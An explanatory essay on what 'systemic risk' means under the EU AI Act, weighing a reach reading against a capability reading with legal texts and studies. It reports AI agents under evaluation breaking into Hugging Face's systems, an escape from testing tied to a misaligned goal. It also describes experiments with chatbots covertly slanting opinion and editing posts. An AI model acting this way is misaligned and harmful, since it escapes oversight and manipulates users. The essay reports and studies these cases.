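# Does systemic risk from frontier AI mean wide societal impact or dangerous capability?

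## How EU law defines systemic risk and where the definition came from

The European Union adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has imposed duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. These models can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build them into many products. Examples include the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

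A smaller group of models has the further label "systemic risk". *Article 55*, in the annotated copy of the Act that the non-profit Future of Life Institute keeps online, lists the extra duties this label places on a model's provider. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the systemic risks that its development, release or use could create. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Act's supervisor within the European Commission, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

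Readers of the Act disagree about what "systemic risk" means, though both sides quote the same few lines of it. On the reach reading, systemic risk is, or at least includes, harm to society from a model that very many people use, whether or not the model is among the most advanced. On the capability reading, it covers only dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, regardless of how many people use the model.

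### The definition, clause by clause

Those lines are in Article 3(65). Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, count three elements in the definition. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. And it must be a risk that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

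The EU definition of systemic risk depends heavily on the term "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Read strictly, "high-impact" means "at the frontier", regardless of how dangerous or widely used a model is. If the most advanced model could not help anyone cause harm, its capabilities would still be high-impact. A model two generations behind would not qualify even if it could guide a novice through making a pathogen, nor would a mediocre model used by half of Europe.

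Within weeks of the political deal, Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, found it unclear whether the Act's high-impact capabilities were the same as the "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" described in a prominent paper of July 2023. That paper had suggested 10^26 arithmetic operations of training as a rough marker for such capabilities. Kutterer also called the Act's definitions tautological, which seems fair, because the law defines systemic risk by high-impact capabilities and high-impact capabilities by whichever models are most advanced.

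The words "specific to" appear to exclude any risk that older and weaker models pose to the same degree, however serious it is, though lawyers dispute how strictly to read the phrase.

The "or" in the middle of the definition joins two ways in which a risk can have a significant market impact, through reach or through harmful effects. On the plain grammar, the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities in both cases. A risk that arises from sheer popularity still has to meet that requirement, while a risk from a frontier model with few users can qualify on its harmful effects alone. The risk must also involve harm, even when its market impact comes from reach. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official list of definitions, describes "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a model does not qualify merely because it changes the way a great many firms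 do business.

The phrase "Union market" is odd in this definition. Hacker and colleagues object that discrimination or false information may do grave damage without a visible effect on the market. They would read the phrase broadly, arguing that EU law builds fundamental rights into the market it regulates. The definition supports this reading by listing fundamental rights among the things a risk may harm, although they concede that the wording is not conclusive.

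The value chain runs from the developer of a model, through the companies that build products on it, to the people who use those products. A flaw or a capability in the model can pass into every product downstream. The clause requires only that the risk *can* spread this way, so the model doesn't need to have many users yet.

### How a model gets the label

The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out classification rules separate from the definition of systemic risk. A model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if it finds "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to that standard.

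Because benchmarks are hard to agree on, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, exceeds 10^25. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as the main training run. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, put the cost of a training run of that size at tens of millions of euros. A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model, because of its particular characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold as technology changes.

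The Act considers a model's users in Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, a law firm's copy of the text, begins with technical measures such as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the training compute. Later criteria cover the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy, its access to tools, and its reach. Under the Act's second presumption, a model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The number of registered end-users also counts, but the annex sets no threshold for it.

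The two presumptions have very different legal effects. A model that crosses 10^25 FLOP is classified as having systemic risk unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. Reaching 10,000 business users meets one criterion on a list, and has no further effect until the Commission weighs the whole list and decides. Ten thousand business customers is not many for a cloud service sold across 27 countries, so an automatic trigger at that level could have caught quite a few unremarkable models.

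It is unclear whether the Commission could designate a popular model that is nowhere near the frontier. Hacker and colleagues think the definition in Article 3(65) governs Article 51, so that high-impact capabilities are necessary for the label but not sufficient. (Their example of insufficiency is a frontier model with near-perfect guardrails.) On that view, the Commission could not designate a model based on the user counts in Annex XIII alone. The Commission gives more weight to reach. Its questions and answers describe systemic risks as large-scale harms from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact", and add that models below the state of the art may pose them through reach, scalability or scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). This guidance does not bind a court, but the Commission is the body that would make the designation.

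Legislators have since amended the AI Act without changing the definitions, the classification rule or Annex XIII. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026.

### The recitals

EU laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislature gives its reasons. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amending regulation, recitals do not bind on their own. Authorities and courts do use them to interpret the articles, so a recital can settle the meaning of an ambiguous article, but it cannot add a route to classification that Article 51 lacks.

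*Recital 110* of the AI Act (Future of Life Institute) says that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". It lists examples from both sides of the dispute: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves on one side, and discriminatory content, disinformation and harm to democratic processes on the other. This passage supports the reach reading more than any other in the Act, because several of the listed harms plainly do not need a frontier model. But a risk can grow with reach without originating in it, so a capability reader can accept the whole sentence and still argue that reach multiplies a danger that capability has to supply.

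The European Commission's *Recital 111* is less consistent. Its key sentence starts from the premise that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities", but concludes that a model should count as presenting such risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The sentence therefore moves from the capability reading to the reach reading. The recital later allows the capability thresholds to take account of how many users a model may affect, which again makes the two readings harder to separate.

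### The drafting in late 2023

The drafting history explains much of the confusion. The Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use and had no category for powerful models. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, days before the member states settled their negotiating position, and a model with no single intended use did not fit the scheme. The European Parliament responded in June 2023 with duties for all foundation models, as general-purpose models were then called. As Kutterer describes them, these duties would have required providers to identify and reduce foreseeable harm to people's health, safety and rights, to the environment and to democratic government, with no separate tier for frontier models.

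In late 2023 the negotiators looked for something narrower. *General purpose AI models and measures in support of innovation* (2024), a commentary by the law firm CMS, records proposals for two tiers, one for "very capable foundation models" and one for widely used general-purpose systems built on a foundation model. The proposals thus separated capability from reach, using the first to classify models and the second to classify the finished systems that people use.

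The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) contains a compromise text of 28 November 2023 that defined systemic risk by either capability or impact. The document is a note from the Council Presidency, which negotiated for the member states. A model would pose systemic risk if it had high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^26 FLOP, or if it had "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", presumed at 10,000 registered business users. The AI Office could add models with equivalent capabilities or impact. A model with ordinary capabilities but a large customer base would therefore have come under the full regime by default.

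The draft was inconsistent, however. Its definition of systemic risk covered risks specific to high-impact capabilities, with the potential for serious negative impact on "products, capital and services" and on society, but did not mention reach. The provider of a popular but unexceptional model would therefore have had to assess and mitigate systemic risks that, by definition, only frontier capabilities could produce. It could also have avoided these duties, since the draft let a provider covered on either ground argue that its model presented no such risks.

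Nine days later, in the leaked compromise of 7 December that Kutterer worked from, reach was no longer a ground for classification but something the Commission may consider. The compute threshold had come down to 10^25, after talks that ranged from 10^21 to 10^26. Reach had also entered the definition of systemic risk, which required both a significant market impact due to reach *and* negative effects on health, safety, rights or society. The final Act replaces that "and" with "or", so a dangerous model with few users can meet the definition, which it could not have done under the December text.

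Parts of the November text remain in the law. Recital 111 describes reach in almost the same words as the abandoned ground for classification. Article 51 still refers to "an impact equivalent" to the standard in its point (a), although that point now concerns only capabilities. In the November text, "impact" could refer to the neighbouring point on reach. The most likely explanation is that the negotiators, under time pressure, moved reach out of the operative rule and never revised the rest of the text to match.

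The negotiators dropped reach as an independent, automatic trigger, which is evidence against the strongest version of the reach reading. But this was a smaller change than removing the idea of reach altogether. They also added reach to a definition that had previously left it out, and Parliament and Council adopted recital 111 with the rest of the text.

### Two older meanings

The phrase "systemic risk" was in use before 2023, and some of the confusion comes from what readers already took it to mean. In finance it refers to cascading failure. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) quotes the standard definition by the economists Kaufman and Scott, "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to the failure of individual parts. The evidence for such risk is that the parts move together. In the standard examples, the bank runs of the 1930s and the crisis of 2008,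 one institution fails and the losses spread to others that have lent to it or hold the same assets. EU law adopted a version of this definition in the 2010 regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the financial system. The regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy.

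The AI Act shares financial regulation's concern with market-wide damage but drops most of its account of how that damage happens. Carey points out that financial systemic risk comes from inside a network of institutions, whereas the Act also covers harm that arises when a model interacts with society. Article 3(65) does not require a cascade, although its reference to spread along the value chain describes something close to one.

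The financial sense of systemic risk gives some support to both readings. Wide dependence on one model can cause correlated failures, which fits the reach reading. But the European Systemic Risk Board's warning on *systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (June 2026) traces a cascade to capability. It describes models that find software vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks in minutes or hours, where human experts had needed days or weeks. Many banks at once could then face more critical flaws than they can safely patch. The Board noted that several developers thought forthcoming models might be too powerful for unrestricted public access, so the danger it described did not depend on a large number of users. It also listed dependence on a small number of AI providers among its concerns.

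The other precedent is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Its systemic risk rules apply based on reach, requiring platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The DSA doesn't define the term but lists four areas of concern: illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security, and a group that includes public health, minors and gender-based violence. Hacker and colleagues describe these harms as spreading horizontally among users, in contrast to harms under the AI Act, which spread vertically from a model into the products built on it.

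Kutterer sees the DSA's structure in the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with basic duties for everyone and heavier ones for a top tier. The drafters changed the criterion for the top tier from a platform's size to a model's capability, but kept the term "systemic risk". They knew the two laws would overlap. The November draft proposed that models embedded in the largest platforms should normally satisfy the AI Act through the platforms' DSA risk assessments, unless significant systemic risks emerged that the DSA did not cover.

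Kutterer describes a study of Russian disinformation, published by the Commission in 2023, that assessed risk under the DSA by combining how harmful the content was in its context with how many people it reached. The more harmful the content, the smaller the audience needed for the risk to be systemic. Kutterer doubts that the method transfers directly to AI models, because a model's output for one user is not on public display as a post is, but she takes it as a hint of how the Commission might approach them.

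## The case that systemic risk is harm to society from wide use

A broader reading of the AI Act starts from the financial meaning of systemic risk, which focuses on how failures spread. Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act's drafters lost sight of this meaning when they tied systemic risk to the most advanced models. In their view, a risk is systemic because of how harm spreads, whether or not the model that starts it is advanced.

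### Four criteria and four levels

They draw four criteria from definitions used in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. The damage must be large in scale, reaching a big part of a system. It may be collective, so that society loses more than the sum of individual losses. It may also be irreversible, or complex, meaning that connections between the parts let a failure cascade in ways nobody can fully predict. They give no rule for weighing the criteria against each other.

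Such harm can arise at four levels. A single widely adopted model can carry one flaw into hundreds of products, so that hiring, lending and content moderation all err in the same way. Several models can fail together because their developers trained them on similar data, which in financial markets could mean many firms selling at once. A model inside a large platform can create a feedback loop, as when a recommendation algorithm promotes whatever holds people's attention and narrows what they see. A model can also become part of an institution, as in predictive policing, where software trained on biased records directs police resources and so entrenches the bias.

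Having many users is only one way for a model to meet the criteria. In the policing example, a few hundred officers might use the system directly while its decisions affect everyone in a city.

### Discrimination at scale

Hacker and colleagues test their criteria on discrimination at scale, by which they mean the systematic unequal treatment of people with protected characteristics through AI systems or platforms. A biased model meets the scale criterion when it affects a substantial part of a protected group across the EU. The harm is collective because disadvantages in work, housing and credit compound each other and eventually change the structure of society. It is hard to reverse because correcting the model does not undo years of exclusion. It also spreads in complex ways, since biased outputs reinforce stereotypes that influence decisions elsewhere, and companies that build on the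 model pass its bias on to their customers.

Complexity seems to be the criterion that fits least well, because stereotypes spread slowly and it is hard to say where a cascade would begin. A larger worry is that the criteria exclude little. Hacker and colleagues apply them to discrimination, false statements by chatbots, and AI's energy and water use, and find that all of these can be systemic. The criteria do exclude isolated errors, but a regulator would need more guidance to decide which other harms to leave out.

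Under the present Act, the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities. The evidence on whether bias grows with model size is mixed. Some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, while implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and OpenAI families. Hacker and colleagues still conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies, largely because the most advanced models are the most widely used and trusted. But this argument depends on wide use, so it would also apply to an older model that stayed popular, and the link to advanced capabilities would disappear.

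Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that the current text only partly supports their view. The word "specific" in Article 3(65) could mean that a category of risk exists only in the most advanced models, which would exclude a great deal, since older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation. It could mean that the level of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models. Or it could mean only that those models have the relevant capability, such as writing text, even if lesser models share it. Hacker and colleagues would prefer this last interpretation, but they accept that the law requires a significantly higher level of risk. Their framework is therefore mainly a proposal for what the law should say, and they concede a good deal to the capability reading of the current text.

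### Rewriting the definition

They argue most strongly for dropping the limit to the "most advanced" models. Older systems also do damage, such as the legacy AI in banks that fails repeatedly. Under the limit, an existing model can fall out of the definition when better models appear, even though the same people use it for the same purposes at the same risk. If progress stalls, nobody can say which models count as the most advanced.

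They would also delete the requirement of a significant impact on the EU market, because they think the listed harms to health, safety, rights and society already limit the definition enough. Until legislators delete it, guidelines or a new recital could adopt their broad reading of the phrase.

A further proposal is to decide separately which risks are systemic and which models should carry the duties in Article 55. Legislators may have good reasons to impose those duties only above a certain level of training compute, benchmark performance or company size, such as sparing small firms or concentrating enforcement on the most likely sources of harm. Neither reason implies that other models cannot cause systemic harm. This seems the most useful of the reforms, because people on both sides could accept it. Someone who takes systemic risk to mean dangerous capability could agree that a mediocre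 chatbot may harm society and still want the heaviest duties to fall only on frontier developers.

Hacker and colleagues want models inside large platforms to be assessed jointly under the AI Act and the DSA. Separate assessments could miss the interaction between a model that produces a biased answer and a recommendation system that carries it to millions of people. Recital 118 of the AI Act keeps the November draft's presumption that a platform's DSA assessment normally covers an embedded model.

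Other researchers use the term just as broadly. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024), an early academic interpretation of the term, includes risks ranging from environmental harm to loss of control over AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" for effects such as those on labour markets and human autonomy. These effects come from the spread of AI as a whole and would be hard to trace to a single model, but the AI Act regulates individual models.

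### Small biases and many users

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, exclude labour markets for that reason and consider only harm from particular models. They wrote the study as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. They asked whether the Act as it stands allows reach to be used alongside other criteria to classify a model, and concluded that it does.

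On this view, the harm is gradual and comes from ordinary use, without anyone misusing the model. A chat assistant influences what information its users see and how they see it, which may slowly shift what they know and believe. The effect of one conversation is trivial, but the effects across millions of users could add up to a change in society. For example, a model might argue against AI regulation whenever someone raises the subject, fall back on gender stereotypes when it writes stories, or treat American customs as the norm. Any reasonably capable language model can have such biases, even if it is not near the frontier.

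Röttger and colleagues concede that these risks are probably less severe than those from frontier capabilities, writing that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", but they argue that the risks from reach are more certain. Experts disagree about how probable an AI-assisted biological attack is, whereas risks from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now" because so many people already use these models. However, the study does not measure the resulting harm. Wide use of biased models exposes many people to the bias, but it may not change their minds.

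### Experiments on users' opinions

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested how bias that nobody had requested from a model affects readers' opinions. They had 1,912 people in the United States read accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's version, and others read a factually accurate summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o, with either its default framing or a deliberate political slant. All then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

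Readers of the default summaries averaged 3.57, against 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia, a gap of about 0.14 standard deviations. A deliberately liberal slant roughly doubled the gap. So a model can shift opinion without false statements or an instruction to persuade. But the experiment covered only two events and one model, and it asked for opinions immediately after the reading. The default summaries also had no statistically significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analyzed separately.

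Effects are much larger when researchers tell a model to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Ten times more training compute was associated with a gain of only about 1.6 points, while a method that picked out the most persuasive replies raised a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. This supports the claim, made by those who define systemic risk as wide societal impact, that influence does not require a frontier model. But Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that people would choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot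 outside a survey.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested conditions closer to everyday use, and the result counts against the threat model. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, in some cases followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The stealth chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into a political argument.

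One point is small, but Röttger and colleagues describe small effects of this kind on each person. Among 50 million voters, one point would amount to half a million people, though Kalla's figure does not scale up so simply. The chatbot argued against whatever each participant already believed, so it pushed people in different directions, while a bias in a popular model would push everyone the same way. Eight weeks is also short compared with years of use. But a deliberate campaign is presumably stronger than an accidental slant, and outside an experiment people also hear from friends, newspapers and rival chatbots. Measuring people separately also leaves out how they influence each other.

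### From individuals to a population

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) modelled that influence in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They first asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the meaning. The models still shifted the posts' positions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism, and models from different developers mostly shifted them in the same direction. Several had only 8 to 12 billion parameters, which puts them far from the frontier.

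Their mathematical model gives each person an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). At each step, everyone averages their original opinion with what their contacts appear to think after the AI has edited the contacts' posts:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of contacts' edited opinions

Here λ is a person's stubbornness. In the simplest version, the AI moves every opinion *x* part of the way towards a fixed point ν. The edited opinion is *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν, where a smaller *m* means heavier editing. The AI then has the same effect as adding one person to the network who is in contact with everyone and never changes their mind.

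Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 with a stubbornness of 0.2, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.8. One edit takes a post from 0.5 to 0.53. Readers then shift a little and write slightly different posts, which the AI edits again, until opinion settles at about 0.59. The total shift is nearly three times that of a single edit, which shows one way a collective effect can exceed what individual encounters would suggest.

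The result depends heavily on stubbornness. If stubbornness is 0.8 instead of 0.2, the same equation gives a final opinion of about 0.507, which is a smaller shift than the edit itself. Kalla's experiment gives some reason to think people are hard to persuade. Tsirtsis and colleagues found amplification in simulations on real social network data, but nobody has yet observed it in a real population.

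They also audited a feature on the social network X in which the chatbot Grok explains users' posts. On abortion, the context Grok supplied agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice posts, and the researchers traced this to one guideline that X had given it. A test of the underlying model without that guideline would have missed the bias, which supports Hacker and colleagues' call to assess models and platforms together.

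### Counting the users

Röttger and colleagues make reach measurable by defining it as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for instance by typing prompts or uploading documents. They leave out people who only read an AI-written article or scroll an AI-selected feed, because otherwise the major models would reach every internet user. This definition is practical, but it excludes the readers of edited posts whom Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled. The study also leaves out models in critical settings such as hospitals and financial systems, where even a few users could matter a great deal.

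Under the proposed scheme, companies that offer access to a model would report its number of users each month, even if another company developed it. A person would count as a user after sending more than a minimum number of requests. Companies would count registered users, or internet addresses where a service needs no registration, and an authority would add up the totals for each model. The study suggests a reporting threshold in the thousands of users and estimates that this would cover hundreds of companies. The number of users might become relevant to systemic risk only once it reaches the millions. Annex XIII sets its presumption at 10,000 users, but these are businesses, and one business may serve a very large number of people.

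That difference causes the main measurement problem. Many companies use a model through an API, a connection that lets their own software send it requests. An API customer may be a lone researcher or the maker of an app with a million users, and the company that runs the API sees one account in either case. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that app makers also report how many users they have, accepting that the authority would count some people twice. They leave open whether the AI Act allows anyone to demand such reports.

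Counting users by model is difficult because people know that they use ChatGPT but seldom know which version is answering. This is one reason the study rejects surveys. A company could also spread its users over several versions that have the same bias but each fall below the threshold. And if rival developers' models share that bias, even a perfect count for one model would understate how many people the bias affects.

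The existing official figures count users of a service. According to OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million monthly recipients in the EU in the six months to 30 September 2026, more than four times the DSA's threshold for the largest services. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) pointed out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, when the published figure was 159.1 million, that search users are only some of ChatGPT's users.

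The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which gives it top-tier status under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Commission announced this in a press release of 31 August 2026, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the DSA's systemic risk duties.

The Commission based this designation on audience size, not on how advanced OpenAI's models are. The DSA therefore already deals with some of the harm from popularity, which partly supports the capability reader's argument that the AI Act need not. But as Vermeulen and Lemoine describe the decision, the new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, while the models behind it also answer questions in other companies' products, many of them too small for the DSA's top tier.

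## The case that systemic risk is dangerous capability at the frontier

People who hold the capability reading think the number of users is the wrong measure of systemic risk. A model that could guide a small group through making a biological weapon or shutting down a power grid would be dangerous even if few people used it. The damage might also be permanent, because nobody can recall a pathogen once it has started to spread, or copies of a model's parameters once the developer has published them.

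Safeguards against this kind of harm also have to be in place before release, when the monthly user counts that the Joint Research Centre study proposed would still be zero. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) fit this argument. They treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run and expect the provider to assess systemic risk from then on. A provider that can foresee crossing the compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, which may be before training starts.

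The argument gained a real example in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was still evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced an assessment by 40 experts under a United Nations mandate. Their co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said three conditions had come together outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

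No test based on reach would have flagged agents that were still under evaluation. But capability was only one of Bengio's three conditions, and the panel's default explanation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic had raised this question.

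### Google's case against counting users

Google made a version of this argument to the Act's negotiators in October 2023, in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It asked them to reject the proposed tier for widely used systems, arguing that risk comes from the "presence of harmful capabilities" and "not scale alone". People with malicious intent will seek out a tool that serves them whether or not it is popular, Google argued, while millions of others may use a model for trivial tasks. It added that user numbers change over time, are known only after release, and are hard to total across all the products that contain a model. Google conceded that wider deployment might make harm from a known risk more likely.

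The paper supports only half of the capability reading. Google also opposed compute thresholds, because small models might be dangerous too. It added that a less capable model can carry more risk if someone deploys it in a sensitive setting or releases it in a form that lets users remove its safety filters. If that is right, a law limited to the most advanced models will miss some dangerous ones. In another of Google's examples, a model has few users, but they make decisions in critical sectors. The risk there depends on where people use the model and hardly at all on what it can do.

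Google had an obvious commercial interest, since it had both advanced models and an enormous number of users, and either threshold could have brought it under the heavier duties. It also asked for voluntary codes and resisted compulsory testing by outsiders. This is a reason to read the paper with care, but safety researchers without Google's stake have since made a similar case.

### How the Code of Practice treats capability and reach

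Some of those researchers wrote the part of the Code of Practice that deals with systemic risk. The Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary and sets out one way for providers to meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support for it, and Meta refused to sign, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant text. Providers that sign must always assess four "specified" risks:

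- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons easier for malicious people to acquire.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort beliefs or behaviour strategically, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

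Harmful manipulation comes closest to the concerns of those who read systemic risk as wide societal impact, but the Code's wording requires a strategy and a target. The unplanned political slant of a popular chatbot, which the Joint Research Centre study raises as a concern, would probably not meet that requirement.

For all other risks, Appendix 1 of the Code separates essential characteristics from contributing ones. The essential characteristics are the three elements of the legal definition, starting with the link to high-impact capabilities. A risk's growth with a model's reach is only a contributing characteristic, which favours the capability reading. But the contributing list also includes growth with capability, irreversible harm, and the power of a few people to cause disproportionate damage, all of which proponents of the capability reading stress when they explain the danger.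 Under the Code, these cannot make up for a missing link to the frontier, so a model some way behind the leaders would fail the test even if it were dangerous or popular.

Other rules in the Code also measure risk by capability. For each specified risk, a provider must define tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. A provider is exempt from the Code's rules on protecting a model against theft if a more capable model is already available to download, probably because a thief would gain little, however many customers the model has.

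The experts who led the drafting, including Bengio, wrote in a statement published with the chapter that they had assumed "only about 5-15 providers" would have systemic risk duties. They reasoned that the core of the legal definition concerns risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They expected the threshold of 10^25 FLOP to cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or give providers a quick way to contest the label. They also wanted the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier, which suggests that they did not regard this reading of the definition as settled.

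In its guidelines, published eight days after the Code, the Commission agrees with the chairs on much of this. A provider whose model is above the compute threshold can avoid the label by showing, for instance with benchmark results, that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission's reason is that systemic risks are "specific to high-impact capabilities". It expects the required level of capability to change as models improve. It will not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, so the frontier model Hacker and colleagues imagined, with its near-perfect guardrails, would keep the label.

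Yet under the guidelines, a model's reach can still matter. The European Commission may accept that a model is not at the frontier and still designate it later under the criteria in Annex XIII, which include user numbers. The Commission's background note to the guidelines describes the models with systemic risk duties as the "most advanced or most impactful", and "most impactful" would be redundant if only the frontier counted.

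### Discrimination and other risks to rights

The Code's drafters at first took a broader view. Their early taxonomy of systemic risks placed discrimination alongside cyber offence and loss of control, according to Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, which summarises a 2025 paper by Theodoros Karathanasis. The third draft, in March 2025, made only the four risks in the final Code compulsory. It moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to a separate list that providers could choose to consider.

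That month, several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act wrote to the Commission that it was dangerous and undemocratic to use a code of practice to narrow a text that legislators had agreed on. Civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, also objected to making these assessments optional. The criteria of Hacker and colleagues support this objection, because they count large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk.

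The final Code partly reversed this change. Measure 2.1 requires providers to list risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, and then to decide which of them are systemic. They must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes. CSET took this to mean that providers should identify systemic risks to fundamental rights as well as the four specified risks. The Commission seems to agree. When it announced the start of enforcement in July 2026, it included threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

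How much this protects anyone depends on the essential characteristics. A provider could put discrimination on its list, conclude that older models discriminate just as much, and stop there. Karathanasis raised the concern that providers would exploit the ambiguity of Article 3(65) in roughly this way. A provider could reach that conclusion honestly, since the evidence on whether bias grows with model size is mixed, but it also has a strong incentive to reach it.

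Those who read systemic risk as dangerous capability reply that other laws deal with discrimination. The AI Act itself has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and these rules regulate the use that does the harm. The 2026 amendments weakened this reply by postponing many of them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply to the main list of high-risk uses from December 2027 and to AI inside regulated products from August 2028. Ordinary discrimination law applies in the meantime, but it mostly binds the employer or lender, who may know little about the model.

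### Evidence that models add to the danger

The capability reading also needs evidence that advanced models make severe harm easier. Researchers call this effect uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful compared with the tools they already had. Uplift is a natural test of whether a risk is specific to the frontier, because a model that helps no more than a search engine creates no new danger.

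In biology, the best-controlled evidence is weaker than the warnings suggest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. Some had only the internet, and others could also use language models. About 5.2% of the model group completed the central set of tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A pooled analysis estimated that its success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore cannot rule out either a substantial benefit or no benefit, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

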